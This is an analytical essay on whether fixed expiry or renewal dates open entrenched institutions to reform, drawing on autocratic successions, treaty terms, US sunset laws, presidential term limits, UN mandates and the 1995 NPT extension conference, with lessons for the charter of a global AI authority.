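Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, offers an explanation for why some regimes survive while a few open dramatically. He argues that economic development builds pressure for democracy, but that a skilful dictator can resist it for decades, so reform comes after he has gone. Income per person in Spain quadrupled under Franco without political reform, yet a few years after his death in 1975 the country was at the top of the democracy ratings. Treisman lists 21 autocrats under whom income per person rose above $6,000. In 16 cases, the country became more democratic in the decade after the leader left. The average gain was 8.1 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.1 for non-democracies in general.

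To check whether a leader's departure itself mattered, Treisman examined 100 cases in which a leader died of natural causes. On a scale from 0 for pure autocracy to 1 for pure democracy, countries with an income of $10,000 per person gained 0.19 more in the decade after the death than countries with an income of $1,000. In decades when no leader left, income made no difference. When a dictator left in a poor country, another usually took over.

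Treisman also looked at shocks that a ruler might survive. Richer countries liberalised much more than poorer ones when a military defeat removed the leader, but not when the leader stayed on after a defeat. There were only 14 cases of the first kind and 13 of the second, so this is suggestive at best. Elections are closer to a scheduled transition point because they force a choice on a known date. Treisman found that they did not bring democratisation in years when the leader stayed. *Autocratic Elections* (2017) describes elections as harmful to a regime's survival in the short term, but one that the incumbent wins seems to offer a weaker chance of reform than a ruler's death.

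Assassination attempts allow a comparison with rulers who lived. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck, so countries where one failed show roughly what would have happened elsewhere if the ruler had survived. In a 2009 paper that Treisman cites, Jones and Olken compared successful and failed attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after a successful attempt on an autocrat than after a failed one. Some of this gap could be due to rulers becoming more repressive after surviving an attack. Even if all of it is due to the deaths, removing an autocrat makes democracy more likely but usually doesn't produce it.

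### When everyone knows who comes next

For most of European history, rulers tried to make successions as uneventful as possible. Thomas Hobbes called the right of succession an "artificial eternity", a way for a state to outlive its rulers. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) tested how well different rules of succession worked, using data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800.

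They start from a dilemma facing an ageing king. If he has no clear heir, his nobles can't expect anyone to reward their loyalty after he dies, so they begin preparing for a struggle over the succession. If he names an heir, he creates a rival who gains from his death. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits, so the nobles know whom to support, and the heir is usually young enough to wait. Under agnatic seniority, the crown passes to the king's brother, who may be nearly as old as the king and so has less time to wait. In elective monarchies, a small elite chose the next ruler, normally from the royal family.

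Domestic rivals deposed 16 per cent of monarchs under primogeniture, 49 per cent under election and 57 per cent under agnatic seniority. After controlling for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, Kokkonen and Sundell estimate that the risk of deposition was about 63 per cent lower under primogeniture than under election. Secure kings may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, which would exaggerate its estimated effect. The risk was still 66 per cent lower when they compared only changes within the same state, but only 12 states had changed their succession rule.

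Kings' deaths were dangerous for their subjects as well. Another study by Kokkonen and Sundell, quoted in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, used the natural deaths of monarchs in 28 states over 800 years and found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war. Their later book with Jørgen Møller covers 27 monarchies. Kokkonen and Sundell's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports that states with primogeniture had fewer civil wars at successions and fewer coups. Successions also gave ordinary people leverage. Between 1000 and 1400, townspeople in many European cities introduced self-government after their lord died. They did better if they had city walls or if the lord left several heirs, and worse if his state was strong.

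Primogeniture fixed who would rule next, but not when. A treaty can set the date of a renewal and still leave its outcome open, so the evidence from monarchies doesn't count against scheduled dates in themselves. It is a warning about renewals whose result everyone already knows, such as a vote where the mandate continues by default and one satisfied member can block any change.

### What happens when people see the end coming

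When a ruler is old or ill, people can plan for his death somewhat as they would for a scheduled event. In *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) used data on leaders' health and found that leaders become more likely to lose power as natural death approaches, especially in autocracies. Supporters have less reason to stay loyal to a ruler they expect to die soon.

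Opponents outside the government may react in the opposite way. *Alternation through Death* (2018), which covers 160 countries between 1960 and 2008, found that violent rebellion against dictators declined as the dictators got older. Its explanation is that people who expect a change soon would rather wait than fight. Tanaka (2018) argues in *Aging gracefully?* that older autocrats are more likely to hold competitive elections, to reduce uncertainty about what will follow them.

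An AI authority's renewal date could have all these effects. Its officials might begin courting the members whose votes they would need, which would help reformers. Governments that disliked the authority might also wait until the renewal to confront it. That would be sensible if the date had real force, but otherwise the authority would have gained several quiet years to entrench itself.

Supporters drift away from an ailing ruler only if they believe he will be gone, so people don't have the same reason to desert officials who expect to win renewal.

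### Which parts of a succession a date can copy

Scheduled chances for reform lack the surprise of a ruler's sudden death, but surprise may not be essential. Jones and Olken got broadly the same results when they excluded heart attacks or air crashes, which are among the most sudden deaths. However, they measured economic growth, and surprise may matter more for politics, where it gives insiders less time to agree on a successor. Insiders would have years to make a deal before a scheduled renewal.

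The loss of the person who held the ruling coalition together seems to matter more. Treisman's results for elections and lost wars suggest this, and Kazakhstan shows what can happen when that person leaves office but keeps power. After 29 years as president, Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the office to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019. As Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe, Nazarbayev kept much of his power as chairman of the Security Council. Tokayev pushed him aside only in January 2022, when mass protests unexpectedly gave him the chance. A renewal date that leaves an authority's officials in their posts would be more like the 2019 handover than the loss of a leader.

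Uncertainty over who will win is easier to create. Members could put forward rival candidates or rival charters, and a close vote would leave the result open until late. But an open contest for power can turn violent, as the European civil wars show, so founders of an AI authority would want some agreement on who governed in the meantime. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) notes that the instability after a monarch's death ended only once a new ruler was established.

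A new ruler's need for support can lead to reform. According to Treisman, rival factions may settle for sharing power, or the leader may appeal to people outside the old elite. An authority whose mandate lapses unless renewed can face similar pressure if its officials need the votes of members who can manage without it.

A scheduled date is most useful for forcing a choice and giving scattered opponents a focal point. The record of successions, though, offers little support for the idea that coordinated protest turns a ruler's death into reform. Treisman found that demonstrations do increase for a while after a ruler dies naturally, as we would expect if the death is a focal point. But when demonstrations increased after a leader's exit, he found no sign that richer countries then liberalised more than poorer ones. His data cover protests reported in newspapers but not private bargaining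 among elites, which he suspects may matter more.

Founders could make a renewal date work more like a ruler's death by requiring the authority's leaders to leave office that day, as term limits require of presidents. They would probably have to replace its AI systems at the same time. Otherwise, a new board that relied on the old systems for advice and enforcement could be in Tokayev's position in 2019, holding the title while its predecessor's choices still determined what the authority did.

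## What counts of treaties, agencies and constitutions show about expiry dates

Researchers have counted what happened to treaties, public agencies and presidencies with fixed end dates. The counts show that such dates are common and that change sometimes follows. They are much weaker evidence that the dates caused the change, because people tend to set expiry dates where they already expect to want something different.

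### Which treaties get an end date

Barbara Koremenos's model predicts that governments will limit a treaty's term when they are unsure what it will bring, and she also built the main data set for testing that idea. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the register in which governments record their treaties. The agreements date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of coders recorded the problem each agreement had to solve, and a separate group recorded its terms. Otherwise, a coder who saw that a treaty expired after five years might have assumed that its drafters were uncertain.

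More than half of the sampled agreements have a limited term. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, reports that just over half of environmental agreements and over 80 per cent of economic ones do. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70 per cent of the sample let members withdraw and 19 per cent had an escape clause, which excuses a member from its obligations in special circumstances. Only 13 agreements had no limited term, withdrawal clause or escape clause. A permanent treaty with no exit would therefore be very unusual, but an authority strong enough to stop its members from leaving could turn an ordinary treaty into one.

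The data fit the model's predictions well. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that limited terms were more common when uncertainty was high and the states disliked risk, and less common when a new negotiation would be costly. The uncertainty is about how the gains from an agreement might shift, either because of outside events or because nobody knows how the agreement will work. For example, when Denmark and Sweden agreed in 1974 to clean up the strait between them, they didn't know how much pollution it contained or how much it could absorb.

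The pattern is roughly visible in simple percentages. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), a working paper with the same title as her later book, covered the first 145 agreements her team had coded. This kind of uncertainty affected 80 per cent of the economic agreements and 48 per cent of the environmental ones, close to the shares of each type with end dates in the full sample.

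A later reanalysis of the 2005 data also considered whether the states already had agreements with each other, which Koremenos had left out. States that did were more likely to limit the term of a new one. Partners who have renewed treaties before presumably worry less that cooperation will break down when a treaty expires. The first members of a global AI authority might have little such experience.

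This is good evidence about why governments choose end dates, but it makes the effect of those dates hard to measure. If governments put them on treaties in fast-changing fields, those treaties will probably change more often whatever their terms. An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 60 of every 100 treaties are in fast-changing fields, where members reform 30 per cent of treaties within ten years, and the other 40 are in stable fields, where they reform 5 per cent. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the treaties in fast-changing fields have an end date, compared with 30 per cent of those in stable fields, and that end dates have no effect on reform.

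| | With an end date | Without an end date |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties in fast-changing fields | 54 | 6 |
| Treaties in stable fields | 12 | 28 |
| Expected reforms | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Share reformed | 25% | 9% |

Treaties with an end date would appear to be nearly three times as open to reform, even though the dates had no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing treaties in the same field, but only if they can measure how much change the parties expected.

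A fair comparison of limited-term and permanent treaties would have to include the permanent ones that states refused to sign, but those never entered the register. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, argues that when uncertainty is high, states often find cooperation too risky without a limited term.

End dates may also get a treaty signed sooner. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. Governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them indefinitely. Difficult subjects might also produce both long talks and open-ended treaties, so the true effect could be smaller. But founders who had to set up an AI authority quickly would have good reason to accept an expiry date, even if they cared little about later reform.

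### What happened when treaties came up for renewal

Koremenos's sample is better for studying how governments write treaties than for following them past their end dates. The UN register counts a renegotiated treaty that replaces an old one as a new agreement, but not an extension. A count of new entries would therefore miss the cases in which members reached the end date and extended the treaty unchanged, which a sceptic would most want to see.

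Individual histories fill some of the gap. The 1962 coffee agreement had a limited term because Brazil and the African producers could not agree on lasting quotas, and it led to further agreements. Members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in the first agreement to 30.8 per cent in 1983. Because quotas also determined votes, Brazil, the dominant exporter, lost power as well as sales. This is a success if the standard is a change in the rules or in who holds power.

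It succeeded under fairly easy conditions, though. African coffee production had been growing fast, so Brazil would have struggled to keep its old share under any treaty that African producers were free to leave. Brazil also needed importing countries to police the quotas, and the United States helped because it feared that falling coffee prices would wreck Latin American economies during the Cold War. The renewals let the terms follow changes in economic power that were already under way. Reformers would need an expiry date to do more than that if power had become concentrated in one place.

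Renewal can also come late. When START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2009, American inspectors lost access to Russian nuclear bases for over a year, until the successor treaty, New START, took effect. Inspections stopped on both sides even though both governments wanted a new treaty.

Bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors, offer many more cases. Nearly all have an initial term, usually ten years, after which either country can withdraw. If neither does, the treaty continues, so these treaties have a continuation default with an exit. Haftel and Thompson (2018, *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*) studied 2,043 treaties that came into force between 1962 and 2007, and followed them up to 2010.

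They found 177 renegotiations, of which about 60 per cent replaced the whole treaty and the rest amended it. In an average year, governments renegotiated about six treaties in every thousand. Around a quarter of renegotiations took place in a treaty's first nine years, before the usual term had ended, so governments that wanted a change often didn't wait for it to end.

Bad experiences did more to prompt renegotiation. Many governments had signed treaties without understanding what they were promising, and found out when a foreign investor took them to arbitration. South Africa reconsidered its treaties after European investors challenged rules meant to increase black ownership in mining. Haftel and Thompson estimate that about 15 per cent of treaties would be renegotiated within thirty years if neither country had faced such claims, and about 25 per cent if the two countries had faced at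 least three in the previous three years. Claims against other countries did not make renegotiation more likely, so governments seem to have learned mainly from claims against themselves.

Countries were also more likely to renegotiate after their government had moved between left and right, and much more likely after joining the European Union, whose rules conflicted with some of their treaties. But changes in the two countries' relative wealth had no measurable effect. This fits poorly with bargaining models in which a state that has grown stronger uses the next opportunity to demand better terms. The reason may be that the treaties continued by default, so the other country could refuse new terms and keep the old treaty unless its partner was prepared to leave.

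*Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (Thompson, Broude and Haftel, 2019) reports that about 300 of more than 3,000 investment agreements had been renegotiated or terminated by then. Since almost every bilateral treaty has an initial term, these figures show that most treaties can pass such a date unchanged, but not how often governments would have renegotiated without one. If members of an AI authority, like these governments, learned mainly from trouble that affected them directly, a calendar date might come years before or after they were ready to act. A charter could add a trigger, such as a serious accident, that would bring the next review forward.

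### Agencies that close unless the legislature renews them

American states have tried a much stricter default, under which an agency closes unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and within about five years some 36 states had one. The legislature normally reviews each agency before its closing date. These conditions favour a scheduled transition point, because the legislature already controls the agency's budget and its members do not depend on the agency to stay in power.

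Common Cause, the campaign group that had promoted sunset laws, surveyed the states in 1982 and found that legislatures had reviewed about 1,500 agencies, closing roughly one in five and changing roughly one in three. Many of these were small boards that licensed a single occupation, and some had little left to do. It is hard to know how many would have closed anyway. The reviews took a lot of staff time and saved less money than supporters had hoped, and about a dozen states later repealed or suspended their sunset laws.

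Texas kept its sunset law, which dates from 1977, and normally reviews each agency every twelve years. By the early 2020s the state had abolished about forty agencies and merged about fifty others or moved their work elsewhere. Most agencies survive their reviews, but the bill that renews them usually changes how they work. A permanent commission, made up mostly of legislators, drafts the recommendations. This commission may matter as much as the deadline, because the agency under review doesn't write the only proposal.

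Expiry dates have also caused problems in Texas. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a routine bill that would have extended several agencies, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. Hardly anyone wanted the board to close, so the governor had to call a special session to save it, which gave Patrick the extra time he wanted for unrelated bills. Romer and Rosenthal had suggested that an agency could exploit the public's fear of losing it, but here a politician outside the agency did so.

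Two years later the legislature failed to renew the state's plumbing board, and the governor kept it open by executive order. If a state would not let its plumbing board lapse, members of an AI authority would surely look for ways to avoid a lapse that put people in danger. The authority's officials could count on this when deciding how much reform to accept.

State agencies are also much weaker than the authority that reformers fear. A licensing board can lobby to survive, but it cannot stay open by force once its legal authority and funding end. The sunset record is therefore good evidence of how a strong renewing body treats weak institutions, but it offers very little evidence of what happens when the institution is stronger than the body that renews it.

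### Presidents who are supposed to leave

Presidential term limits are a better test of whether a date can remove a powerful incumbent. The date is known years ahead, the president usually controls the government until it arrives, and many presidents would like to stay.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), by Mila Versteeg, Timothy Horley, Anne Meng and colleagues, covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About one third of those who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay longer. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. Roughly two thirds of all attempts succeeded.

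Together, these fractions imply that about 22 per cent of presidents who reached the limit stayed past it. Outside the strongest democracies, perhaps a third did. This is a fairly good record for a rule that requires the most powerful person in a country to give up the job. However, some of those who left may have been too weak or unpopular to try to stay, or may not have wanted to. Countries with very secure dictators may also have no term limit to evade.

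None of the presidents in the survey simply ignored the constitution. Most of those who tried to stay sought to amend it. Others adopted a new constitution and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, or asked a court to set the limit aside, as Evo Morales did successfully in Bolivia in 2017. Vladimir Putin let Dmitry Medvedev hold the Russian presidency for four years and then took it back. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Joseph Kabila stayed two extra years while the government put off the election.

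The usual threat to a scheduled date, then, is that the incumbent changes it beforehand by apparently lawful means. An expiry clause that the authority's own governing board could amend would offer little protection. Courts also offered little protection in most of the cases that Versteeg and colleagues studied, although Colombia's constitutional court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010.

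Attempts to extend a ruler's time in office failed mainly because many people resisted them. In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré had ruled for 27 years when he asked parliament in 2014 to let him run again. Crowds stormed the parliament building on the day of the planned vote, and he fled the country. The planned vote seems to have helped protesters coordinate. This result is more encouraging than the evidence on protest after rulers' deaths, although Compaoré did not have loyal AI forces to protect him.

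### Voters who decline to reopen a constitution

In fourteen American states, the constitution requires a regular vote on whether to call a convention that could rewrite it. The interval is ten years in some states, sixteen in Michigan and twenty in others. These votes come close to what Jefferson wanted, except that the old constitution stays in force if voters say no. They also let people outside the government make the decision.

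Rhode Island's voters called a constitutional convention in 1984. From then until the end of 2024, every scheduled state vote on whether to call a convention failed to produce one. Many were not close, including New York's in 2017, when about 83 per cent voted no.

Two of the failures resulted from how votes were counted. In Hawaii in 1996, slightly more people voted yes than no, but the state's supreme court held that blank ballots counted against the proposal. In Maryland in 2010, about 54 per cent of those who answered the question voted yes, but the constitution required a majority of everyone who voted in the election. Anyone who skipped the question was in effect voting to keep the old constitution. A similar rule for an AI authority would in effect count absent or undecided members as supporters of the existing terms.

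Most of the other refusals probably reflect caution. A convention can usually propose changes to any part of a constitution, so any group that values a particular clause has reason to fear a convention. Before the New York vote, trade unions worried about public pensions and environmental groups worried about protected forests, so both campaigned on the same side as conservatives. These opponents only had to agree on keeping the constitution as it was, whereas supporters of reform disagreed about what to change.

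These states have other ways to amend their constitutions, and they use them often. Voters may refuse a convention because they can get the changes they want more safely, one at a time. The record suggests that a regular opportunity probably won't be enough to bring reform by itself when the existing rules continue by default, though it doesn't prove that people would refuse their only chance to correct a bad constitution. A review with a limited agenda might frighten fewer people, but someone would have to decide what to leave out.

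### UN mandates that nobody has to renew

Most United Nations mandates have no end date. A mandate is an instruction from member states to do something, such as write a report or run a programme. By the UN's count, more than 40,000 resolutions since 1946 have contained mandates. The UN's *Mandate implementation review* (2025) examines how the organisation creates, carries out and reviews them. Secretary-General António Guterres had his staff prepare it as part of a wider reform called UN80.

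Around 86 per cent of active mandates have no sunset clause or review that could end them, according to The Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* (2025). More than 30 per cent of the topics on the UN General Assembly's agenda in 1990 were still there in 2024. Over 15 per cent of the Assembly's new mandates in 2024 came with no new money, and the number of such mandates had quadrupled since 2000.

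Some of the same figures suggest that the clutter has a cause other than missing end dates. The Assembly votes on new resolutions on many subjects every year, so members already have a regular chance to revise them. Yet many of these resolutions pass with little change, and more than half repeat over 80 per cent of an earlier text. Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025) reports that Guterres told the Assembly effective reviews were "the exception, not the rule".

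Repeating last year's text takes little effort and offends nobody. A member that wanted to drop a programme would have to argue with the countries that benefit from it, probably for a small saving. Even with an expiry clause, members could renew the programme by habit. The Security Council's peacekeeping mandates are a more serious test of expiry dates because they need regular votes and a renewal can fail.

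The review proposed putting expiry clauses in new resolutions, according to IISD's *UN80 Initiative Launches Report Reviewing Implementation of Mandates*. This would not affect existing mandates unless members later decided otherwise. The Assembly then set up a working group open to all member states, according to IISD's *UNGA Establishes Informal Ad Hoc Working Group on UN80 Initiative* (2025). The countries that would have to accept end dates therefore also passed the mandates and may still benefit from them. Dziuda and Loeper foresaw this difficulty in getting members to adopt a sunset rule.

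### What a better test would look like

Governments choose which institutions get an expiry date, but they often set the date long before it arrives. When Texas gave an agency a review date twelve years away, nobody could know whether there would be a recession or a scandal that year. Researchers could therefore use review dates much as Jones and Olken used rulers' deaths, following the same agency over several cycles to see whether it changed more around its review dates than at other times.

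The Texas legislature has six regular sessions in twelve years. If review dates made no difference, about one sixth of an agency's major reforms would fall in the session when it came up for renewal. If half of them did, that would show that the date clearly affected when reform happened. Researchers would have to define major reforms in advance, since a renewal bill always makes some changes, and exclude cases where the legislature moved the date in response to events.

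This would still not show that the state ended up with more reform. Legislators who know that a review is coming may hold back proposals they would otherwise have made earlier. An agency may also improve before its review in order to survive, and a narrow count around the review date would leave out those improvements. Researchers would need to compare the total over a whole cycle with the total for similar agencies that have no expiry date. Because states adopted and dropped their sunset laws at different times, researchers could compare, for example, barber licensing boards in states with and without such a law, before and after each change. Even this comparison would be uncertain if states tended to adopt the laws when they already wanted to cut government.

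Random assignment would deal with most of that problem. The UN could put expiry clauses in half of its new routine mandates, chosen by lot, and leave the other half open-ended. After ten years, it could count how many mandates members had ended, rewritten or renewed word for word in each group. The stakes would be low enough for members to accept the lottery, but for the same reason the result would apply only loosely to an institution that would fight to survive.

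Researchers can't run experiments on powerful incumbents, so the best available evidence would come from close comparisons. Because a constitution fixes the end of a president's second term long in advance, researchers could compare presidents who face a binding limit with similar presidents who may run again. They would need to record attempts to change the limit, starting years before the term ends, and count a hand-picked successor separately from a real loss of control. Otherwise, Medvedev's four years as president would count as a success for term limits.

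## The 1995 decision on whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the spring of 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met to decide how long it would last. Almost every country belonged to the treaty by then, and governments that were unhappy with it saw the deadline as their best chance to bargain with the nuclear powers. Participants left unusually full accounts, which make it possible to compare what those governments gained from the deadline with what they gave up.

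Bunn, an American lawyer who helped to negotiate the treaty, describes it as a compromise between countries with and without nuclear weapons (Bunn 1994). Countries without them promised not to acquire any and to let international inspectors check their nuclear activities. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons for the time being but could not pass them on. Article VI also required them to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. All members agreed to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty took effect in 1970, though France and China joined only in 1992.

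### Why the drafters put in a date

Neither superpower wanted the treaty to have an end date. *Networked Nonproliferation*, by the political scientist Michal Onderco, explains that the first American draft, in 1965, and the first Soviet draft, in 1967, would both have lasted indefinitely. American officials expected a review conference after five years to satisfy the doubters.

Several European governments opposed making the treaty permanent. West German officials feared that their industry would fall behind in nuclear technology. The Swiss thought a permanent commitment hardly conceivable in a field that was changing so fast. Italy's delegate compared a permanent treaty to an "iron corset" that would burst if later generations couldn't adjust it. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) adds that West Germany and Italy wanted to keep open the option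 of a European institution with its own nuclear weapons, and disliked giving up such weapons forever while the nuclear powers made no promise to disarm.

In 1966 Adrian Fisher, deputy head of the US arms control agency, suggested that the treaty last only five or ten years, with a conference in the last six months to decide whether to continue it. He thought this would make the treaty easier for West Germany to accept. The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, believes that Washington never took up the idea. Once the allies began to object, American officials heard that the German chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, wanted a limit of perhaps 15 years to make the treaty acceptable to his party, according to a declassified document from the National Security Archive.

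Italy then formally proposed that the treaty have a fixed term and renew itself for the same length each time, but only for governments that had not given six months' notice of leaving. This would have given every member a regular and easy exit. The American and Soviet drafters accepted fixed periods but refused the exit. They set the first period at 25 years, perhaps because the nuclear age was about 25 years old. When Italy tried to put the exit back, the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, sent Italy's foreign minister an agitated note. Italy gave way and voted for the text.

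The superpowers got a treaty that was hard to leave. Under a separate clause, a member can withdraw only if it gives three months' notice to all other members and the UN Security Council, and states which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests in danger. In return, the allies postponed the decision on whether to make the treaty permanent for 25 years.

By 1995 those allies no longer needed the date. American security guarantees and military aid had eased their fears, and nuclear weapons seemed less desirable in countries such as Germany. Most of the remaining opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, whose main complaint was that the nuclear powers had not disarmed. Italy and Germany had won the date to protect their own freedom of action, but other countries were now using it for a different purpose. The founders of a global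 AI authority likewise could not be sure who would use their renewal date a generation later.

### Three options and a legal trap

Article X.2 required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide whether to continue it "indefinitely" or extend it for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all members, whether or not they attended. The drafters did not include immediate termination as an option or specify what would happen if no option won a majority.

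The decision needed a majority of all members, including those absent, so absences raised the share of attending members who had to agree. Bunn, writing when he expected about 170 members, calculated that 86 would have to vote for the same option, or about 63 per cent of those present if only 80 per cent attended. By the time of the conference there were 178 members, so an option needed 90 votes to win.

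Bunn pointed out that the treaty authorised only one extension conference, so there was a strong case that a second would be illegal. If members extended the treaty for a single fixed period, it might therefore end when that period ran out. Some non-aligned governments had suggested an extension of just two years, to force the nuclear powers to agree on a ban on nuclear tests. On Bunn's reading, this could have ended the treaty in 1997, and he feared that countries would start preparing weapons programmes in case it did. Venezuela evidently read the treaty differently, because it later proposed an extension that would lead to another extension conference, but members never had to settle the question.

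Bunn thought the word "periods" offered a safer way to keep some leverage. He and a colleague traced the word to Italy's proposal and argued that the 1995 conference could approve a series of periods, each following automatically unless a majority voted to stop. In January 1995 the South African diplomat Peter Goosen presented another version, from a legal opinion, in which each new period would need a vote in favour.

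| Choice in 1995, with 25-year periods | What would happen in 2020 | Votes needed, out of 178 |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The treaty continues | No vote takes place |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends, on Bunn's reading | No vote could renew it |
| Successive periods, renewed automatically | The treaty continues unless members stop it | 90 to end it |
| Successive periods, each needing approval | The treaty ends unless members renew it | 90 to save it |

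Both kinds of successive period would have given members another vote in 2020, but critics of the nuclear powers would have had much more bargaining power if each period needed approval. Under automatic renewal, the critics would have had to persuade 90 governments to end a treaty that most of them valued. If each period needed approval, 89 governments could have ended the treaty by voting no or not attending.

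### The campaign for permanence

Supporters of indefinite extension at first lacked a majority. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020), an edited record of former diplomats' discussion of the negotiations, reports that barely half the treaty's members came to a preparatory meeting in September 1994. A similar turnout at the conference would have made it almost impossible to win 90 votes. Western governments urged more countries to join the treaty and attend the conference, and by November the Americans had concluded that they would have to offer some concessions.

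Some concessions came before the conference opened. The United States dropped its demand for a right to leave a future test ban after ten years, and Britain and France stopped insisting on a right to test in exceptional circumstances. The Acronym Institute records that on 23 March governments agreed on a mandate to negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. On 11 April, six days before the opening, the Security Council passed a resolution on protecting non-nuclear members from nuclear attack. The timing suggests that the deadline helped, although the end of the Cold War had also made such steps easier.

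The 1995 deadline seems to have put little pressure on the nuclear powers until it was close. Bunn notes that the test ban and the ban on weapons material were already at the top of the disarmament agenda when the treaty took effect, 25 years before the deadline, but that the United States did not propose them again until 1993.

The conference opened in New York on 17 April with 175 of the treaty's 178 members present. Its president was the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala. His memoir, *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005), includes a count of the positions taken in the 116 opening speeches. Thirty-five governments called for an indefinite and unconditional extension, and another 44 supported indefinite extension without mentioning conditions. Seven Arab states would support it only if every country joined the treaty, a condition aimed chiefly at Israel.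 Three governments opposed it outright, 18 expressed no preference, and most of the rest wanted a limited or rolling extension. The 79 supporters were 11 short of a majority of the members, though many governments had not spoken.

Canada took on the job of finding the rest. Rauf and Johnson (1995), in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, describe its methods in detail; Rauf was a member of the Canadian delegation. Canada had drawn up a list of 74 governments to lobby in March and April, of which 28 were undecided, 19 leaned against indefinite extension and 27 leaned towards it. At the conference it collected signatures for a one-sentence resolution. It had 65 by 1 May, 90 by 4 May and 103 when it presented the resolution on 5 May. Some governments that favoured indefinite extension, including Australia and Sweden, delayed signing because they feared that an early majority would end the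 talks on what the nuclear powers should offer in return.

Some of the lobbying was more forceful. President Clinton and the retired general Colin Powell both wrote to Nelson Mandela in February to ask for South Africa's support. Canada's disarmament ambassador, Christopher Westdal, said afterwards that powerful countries had applied pressure, as they often do on important issues. Participants told Onderco and Nuti that the White House had also asked Mexico's leader to silence the country's chief delegate, Miguel Marín Bosch, and Venezuela's leader to remove its chief delegate, Adolfo Taylhardat. Both delegates were promoting other proposals. Dhanapala noticed that Marín Bosch was unusually subdued, and Taylhardat left before the conference ended.

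Fear of this kind of pressure led to a dispute over how to vote. Non-aligned governments wanted a secret ballot, while the Western and Eastern groups wanted each country to declare its vote openly. They argued for most of the conference without reaching agreement, so the secretariat prepared for both methods. An AI authority's founders could avoid such a dispute by fixing the voting method in the charter, before anyone knows which method will favour them.

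Rauf and Johnson think much of the pressure was unnecessary, because many governments had already decided that a lasting treaty served their own security. They also think the repeated lobbying, which some governments resented, made non-aligned countries keener on a secret ballot and on stronger promises from the nuclear powers.

### Why the opponents could not agree

Governments that disliked a permanent extension wanted different alternatives. Nigeria preferred a single fixed term. Indonesia and Iran wanted a rolling extension, but for a long time could not agree on the length of each period. Egypt cared most about Israel's nuclear programme and would not commit to any option without progress on it. When non-aligned ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, on 25–27 April, a group led by Benin and South Africa argued for indefinite extension, and the meeting ended without a common position.

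On 5 May, Indonesia and ten other governments formally proposed extending the treaty for 25-year periods that would renew automatically unless a majority voted to stop. The proposal eventually had 14 sponsors. Rauf and Johnson suggest that it might have attracted far more if the movement's leaders had put it forward months earlier. Everyone had known the date of the decision since the treaty took effect in 1970, so the opponents had ample time to prepare. A date known in advance can help scattered opponents coordinate, but in this case it settled only when they would act. They still had to agree on what to ask for, while the other side had a single simple demand and the support of the world's strongest governments.

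Many of the opponents also needed the treaty. If it lapsed, their neighbours would be free to build nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers would still have theirs. In bargaining models, an expiry date favours whichever side can best manage without the agreement, and few non-aligned countries were in that position. They had some leverage, because the United States badly wanted to stop countries such as Iraq and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, but ending the treaty would have put their own security at risk too.

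### South Africa's proposal and a decision without a vote

South Africa had dismantled its small nuclear arsenal before joining the treaty in 1991. Jean du Preez, one of the country's delegates, recalls in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026) that officials presented the options to the deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, at a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, preferred a limited extension. Mbeki thought the treaty too important to risk and chose indefinite extension, with a set of principles that would carry moral weight without putting the treaty's survival in doubt. Goosen and du Preez drafted the principles overnight.

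Nzo presented the plan on 19 April. Under it, members would agree on principles for disarmament and non-proliferation, use them as a "yardstick" at every future review, and strengthen the review process. Dhanapala saw this as a way to satisfy governments that were willing to accept permanence but wanted something in return. He would have preferred automatic 25-year renewals, but as president he most wanted to avoid a divisive vote, which he thought would damage confidence in the treaty.

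Dhanapala moved the real bargaining into a private group of about 25 delegations, chosen to represent every region and camp. The coordinators of the main blocs took drafts back to their members and returned with objections. He asked South Africa to split its proposal into two documents, and held back his own text on the extension until both were nearly complete. On 8 May, with three rival resolutions from Canada, Mexico and Indonesia awaiting a vote, he persuaded the conference to wait another 48 hours.

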